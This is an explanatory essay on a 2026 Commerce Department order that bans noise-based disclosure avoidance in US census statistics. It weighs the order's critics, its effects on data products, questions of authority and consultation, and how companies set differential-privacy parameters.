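The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* adds that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. Small groups had the strongest grounds for these concerns. But the official in Boston who acknowledged the harm to small groups attributed it to disclosure avoidance in general, which also includes coarsening and suppression. The Bureau acknowledges that these two methods can reduce the detail published, particularly for small areas and groups.

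Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the session, called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a non-profit that works on government data, agreed from the audience. He called ε a "masked" decision, a policy choice that staff had long presented as technical. This argument, which is close to what Dwork wrote in 2008, is the best defence of the order. If the choice of ε was never purely technical, career staff had no special right to make it, and a cabinet secretary who answers to an elected president may have a stronger claim.

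### The objections

*An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) argues that the order will produce weaker protection, less useful statistics or both. Many other leading researchers co-signed the piece, a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. The signatories accept that coarsening and suppression worked well for most national totals, but explain that the Bureau turned to noise because users wanted finer detail than those methods could safely provide. The ban covers swapping, used in the census since 1990; noise, used in a set of workforce statistics since 2002; and differential privacy, used in a map of commuting since 2008.

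Their main example shows how published totals can still reveal confidential figures. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing a brewery's staff numbers would break the law, so the Bureau publishes only totals that cover two businesses each. Suppose (the numbers are invented here) that these are 17 employees in North Bend's beer businesses, 28 in South Bend's, 32 in the county's breweries and 13 in its bottling companies. Many combinations fit these four totals. But the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned, and if the Bureau also publishes that publicly owned beer businesses employ 20 people, the five totals together reveal the staff numbers of all four businesses, though no single total does. The North Bend brewery, for example, employs half of 32 − 28 + 20, which is 12.

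Larger tables have the same weakness. Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction theorem depends on the size of the errors, not on whether they are random, so it also applies to rounded counts.

Dwork and her co-signatories also call the order political. They trace it to Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration, and to the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, who now runs the Office of Management and Budget. The center had complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even if the census asked about citizenship. The co-signatories say this is the protection that Title 13 requires. The center's complaint is good evidence of what some supporters wanted, but weaker evidence of the secretary's own motives. Officials in Boston denied any political aim, according to Talking Points Memo.

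In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines disputes the premise that noise reduces accuracy. He writes that the Bureau adopted differential privacy for 2020 because, of the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, it kept the statistics most useful. The results were still less accurate than in 2010, and for the first time users could see the errors. He adds that noise stopped some people from using census tables to reconstruct individual records, so they lost information the law had never allowed them to have.

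Like Dwork, the Association of Public Data Users expects the outcome to be less privacy, less usable data or both, according to its *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026). At least three speakers in Boston accepted that the government may prioritize accuracy but said the agency's experts should choose the method. Jarosz and colleagues, who write as data users, report that officials answered with anecdotes and offered no systematic evidence that noise had damaged trust.

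### What happened to the statistics

The order's first visible effect came on 4 August, when the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 results of the American Community Survey while it assessed the order's impact. The survey is the only source of local estimates for most of its more than 40 topics, according to the Census Bureau (2026). The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order for the delay in a letter to Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The American Statistical Association was among those who signed.

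The Bureau released the figures on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. On the same day, CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables containing small numbers with those of the previous four years. It found no conclusive evidence that less data was available. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but the release was an easy test, because the one-year figures cover only places with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables, and coarsening removes the most data from small places. Figures for small places come from five years of combined data, and the first such file without any noise is due for 2029. CTData also did not check whether an attacker could learn more from the new figures.

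The other effects vary widely:

| Product | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Main economic indicators | Little change, because most already rely on suppression |
| Figures on local businesses | The Bureau is looking for a replacement for noise |
| Workforce statistics from state records | Noise continues for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it |
| 2030 redistricting data | Probably less detail than in 2020 |

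Officials warned that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas.

Accounts of the Boston session differ on how much will disappear. Hart was assured that no product would end because of the order. Talking Points Memo, relying on notes by audience members, reported that whole datasets would disappear. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a product can keep its name but lose many of its tables.

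The order may also affect what the census collects. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for 2030 cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation, and they consider that reason a pretext. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that in September the administration formally proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity, which the census has covered since 1790, and to leave noncitizens without a green card out of a key set of results. If the Bureau cannot safely publish detailed racial data without noise, the ban on noise becomes an argument for not collecting the data.

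### What a government may fix

The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) separates policy questions from statistical ones. It holds that accountable officials should decide how much risk is acceptable, how much accuracy to give up for protection, and who bears the risk. The agency's staff should decide which method meets a given risk target with the least loss, and how to build and test it. The paper takes no position on whether the order should stand.

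A government that wants more accuracy can give it more weight without changing the method. Under Abowd and Schmutte's welfare rule, a thousandfold increase in the weight on accuracy raises the best ε tenfold. A government could also set a ceiling on risk, such as a rule that nobody who starts out 50% sure of something may end up more than 90% sure, and have specialists find the most accurate method that stays below it. Either instruction settles the value question and lets specialists look for a point on the privacy–accuracy frontier.

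A ban on a method can leave everyone below the frontier. In the village, rounding to the nearest 5 and adding noise at ε = 1 have the same typical error, but only the noise limits what a neighbour can learn, so banning noise gives up that protection without improving accuracy. The ban can also reduce accuracy. If a health planner needs the number of patients under 40, a noisy count would typically be wrong by 1.4. With the wider age groups, she knows only that 15 patients are under 65, and if she splits them evenly she will be wrong by more than five.

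The Data Foundation reads the order more charitably, as a policy choice about how far a published figure may depart from what the agency collected. Coarsening a figure makes it less detailed but keeps it true, and withholding it misleads nobody. Some people may prefer a government that publishes less to one that knowingly publishes wrong numbers, even slightly wrong ones, and officials may legitimately act on that preference. But the preference only partly supports the order. It would also rule out random rounding, which the Bureau still allows, and the reason given in the order is accuracy, not literal truth. Whether noise makes statistics less accurate than the alternatives is mostly a factual question, and the answer depends on which figures people need.

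The boundary between policy and method is also less clear than the two lists suggest. The Data Foundation counts dividing a given budget among statistics as a statistical task, yet in 2020 that division determined how accurate the figures for tribal areas would be. It also acknowledges that the law makes the statistical agencies responsible for choosing appropriate methods, so it is unclear where a secretary's authority ends.

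Congress could settle this, and it has restricted a census method before. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the Census Act forbids using sampling to divide House seats among the states. Legislators could also set a maximum risk by statute. They would have to debate it in public, and the next secretary could not reverse it alone. But a number in a statute would be slow to change when attacks improve. So far Congress has mostly asked questions. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has pressed the agencies on whether the order had enough technical evidence and whether they had consulted experts.

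### A trade-off without a number

Cook told the Boston audience that the Bureau had not changed its interpretation of Title 13 and still may not publish anything that permits re-identification. If protection stays the same and each published figure becomes more accurate, the Bureau has to publish less detail. Hawes acknowledged this trade-off, saying that consequences were "unavoidable."

With noise, the Bureau could at least state how much privacy it was giving up for accuracy. Ordinary rounding has no finite ε. It always turns a true count of 13 into 15 and never turns a 12 into 15, so one person's data can change the probability of publishing 15 from one to zero. No finite ε allows that, because ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. Withholding counts below a threshold has no finite ε for the same reason. Random rounding to multiples of 5 is only slightly better, because it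 meets the definition only with a δ of 0.2, which is enormous.

Without ε there is also no privacy budget. Analysts can test a coarsened table by attacking it, but the result depends on the attack they try and on what else the Bureau has published. Two tables may each pass when tested alone but fail when combined, as the five brewery totals do, and there is no rule for adding up their risks. One question Hart says the Bureau has yet to answer is what method will replace formal privacy accounting. Officials said they would assess risks case by case.

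The Bureau still has to choose many numbers, including the rounding base, the smallest count it will publish and the smallest place that gets its own table. Each is as much a social choice as ε. These numbers are easier to understand than ε, and a mayor can object to a rule that leaves her town without a table. But they measure the detail that data users lose, not how much an attacker could learn about respondents. The people whose privacy is at stake therefore have even less basis for holding the Bureau accountable than they had in 2020.

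### Consultation in 2020 and in 2026

| | 2020 census method | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | Senior career officials at the Census Bureau | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Notice | Almost four years before the first publication | None: in force on the day of issue |
| Public comment | Several rounds, on trial data | None before the decision |
| Trial data | Five versions before the final settings | First version due in 2027, for the 2030 census |
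| Published measure of privacy loss | ε = 19.61 for the redistricting file | None |

According to Abowd, Sexton and colleagues, the Bureau told its scientific advisers in September 2016 that it was studying the threat of reconstruction, and told them a year later that it would use differential privacy. Data users later tested the trial figures, presented the errors at a National Academies workshop and persuaded the Bureau to change both the algorithm and ε. But they had no comparable say in whether to use differential privacy, because the Bureau announced that decision two years before it published any trial figures. Unelected officials then chose a value of ε that few people outside the field could interpret.

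The person who made the 2026 decision had a clearer political mandate but gave the public much less to judge it by. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls this the first known order to override a statistical agency's expertise in this way. The law does not normally require public comment on internal orders of this kind, though Dwork and her co-signatories say that the department skipped procedures it was legally required to follow. The Under Secretary for Economic Affairs, the official best placed to explain the department's reasons, did not attend the Boston session. The administration did invite public comments on its proposal to drop the race questions, with a deadline of 2 November, according to CTData (2026).

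The Data Foundation argues that a change of this size called for open comment and a published assessment of how it would affect each product's usefulness and risk. That standard seems right, and it favors no particular method. It would have improved the 2020 decision too, since the Bureau never set out a case for 19.61 that respondents could weigh. One change in the order might easily have passed such a review. The Bureau kept the details of swapping secret for decades, and The Boston Globe's *There’s a simple solution to the latest census fight* (2021) points out that nobody outside could measure or correct the biases swapping caused. A ban on secret methods would have solved that problem while keeping differential privacy, whose noise anyone can study.

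### When a company decides

A company usually needs nobody's approval to set ε. No general US law requires it to use differential privacy, keep ε below a certain value or publish its choice. An engineer who picks a weak privacy setting for a keyboard or a language model has normally broken no rule, whereas Census Bureau staff can go to prison for violating Title 13.

Companies are subject to laws against deception. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that mislead consumers, so advertising ε = 1 per person when the guarantee covers only one day would be risky. But this gives firms a reason to say little, because a promise to "protect your privacy with advanced technology" is too vague for anyone to check. In 2017, outside researchers had to reverse-engineer Apple's software to learn its daily privacy budget. European regulators have broader powers. They can fine a company up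 to 4% of its worldwide turnover for misusing personal data and demand to see how it protects that data, but they have no legal maximum for ε to enforce.

Customers, unlike census respondents, can also leave. This works best when they know what they are getting and can switch to a rival service, but few firms compete on ε. Leaving doesn't change statistics already published or models already trained. It also doesn't help people who were never customers, such as someone whose blog ends up in a language model's training data. She has no contract with the developer and no vote on its board, and she may never find out that her writing was used. Google was not legally required to publish VaultGemma's ε, δ and unit of privacy, but it did, and outsiders can use them to work out how little the guarantee covers for a person like her.
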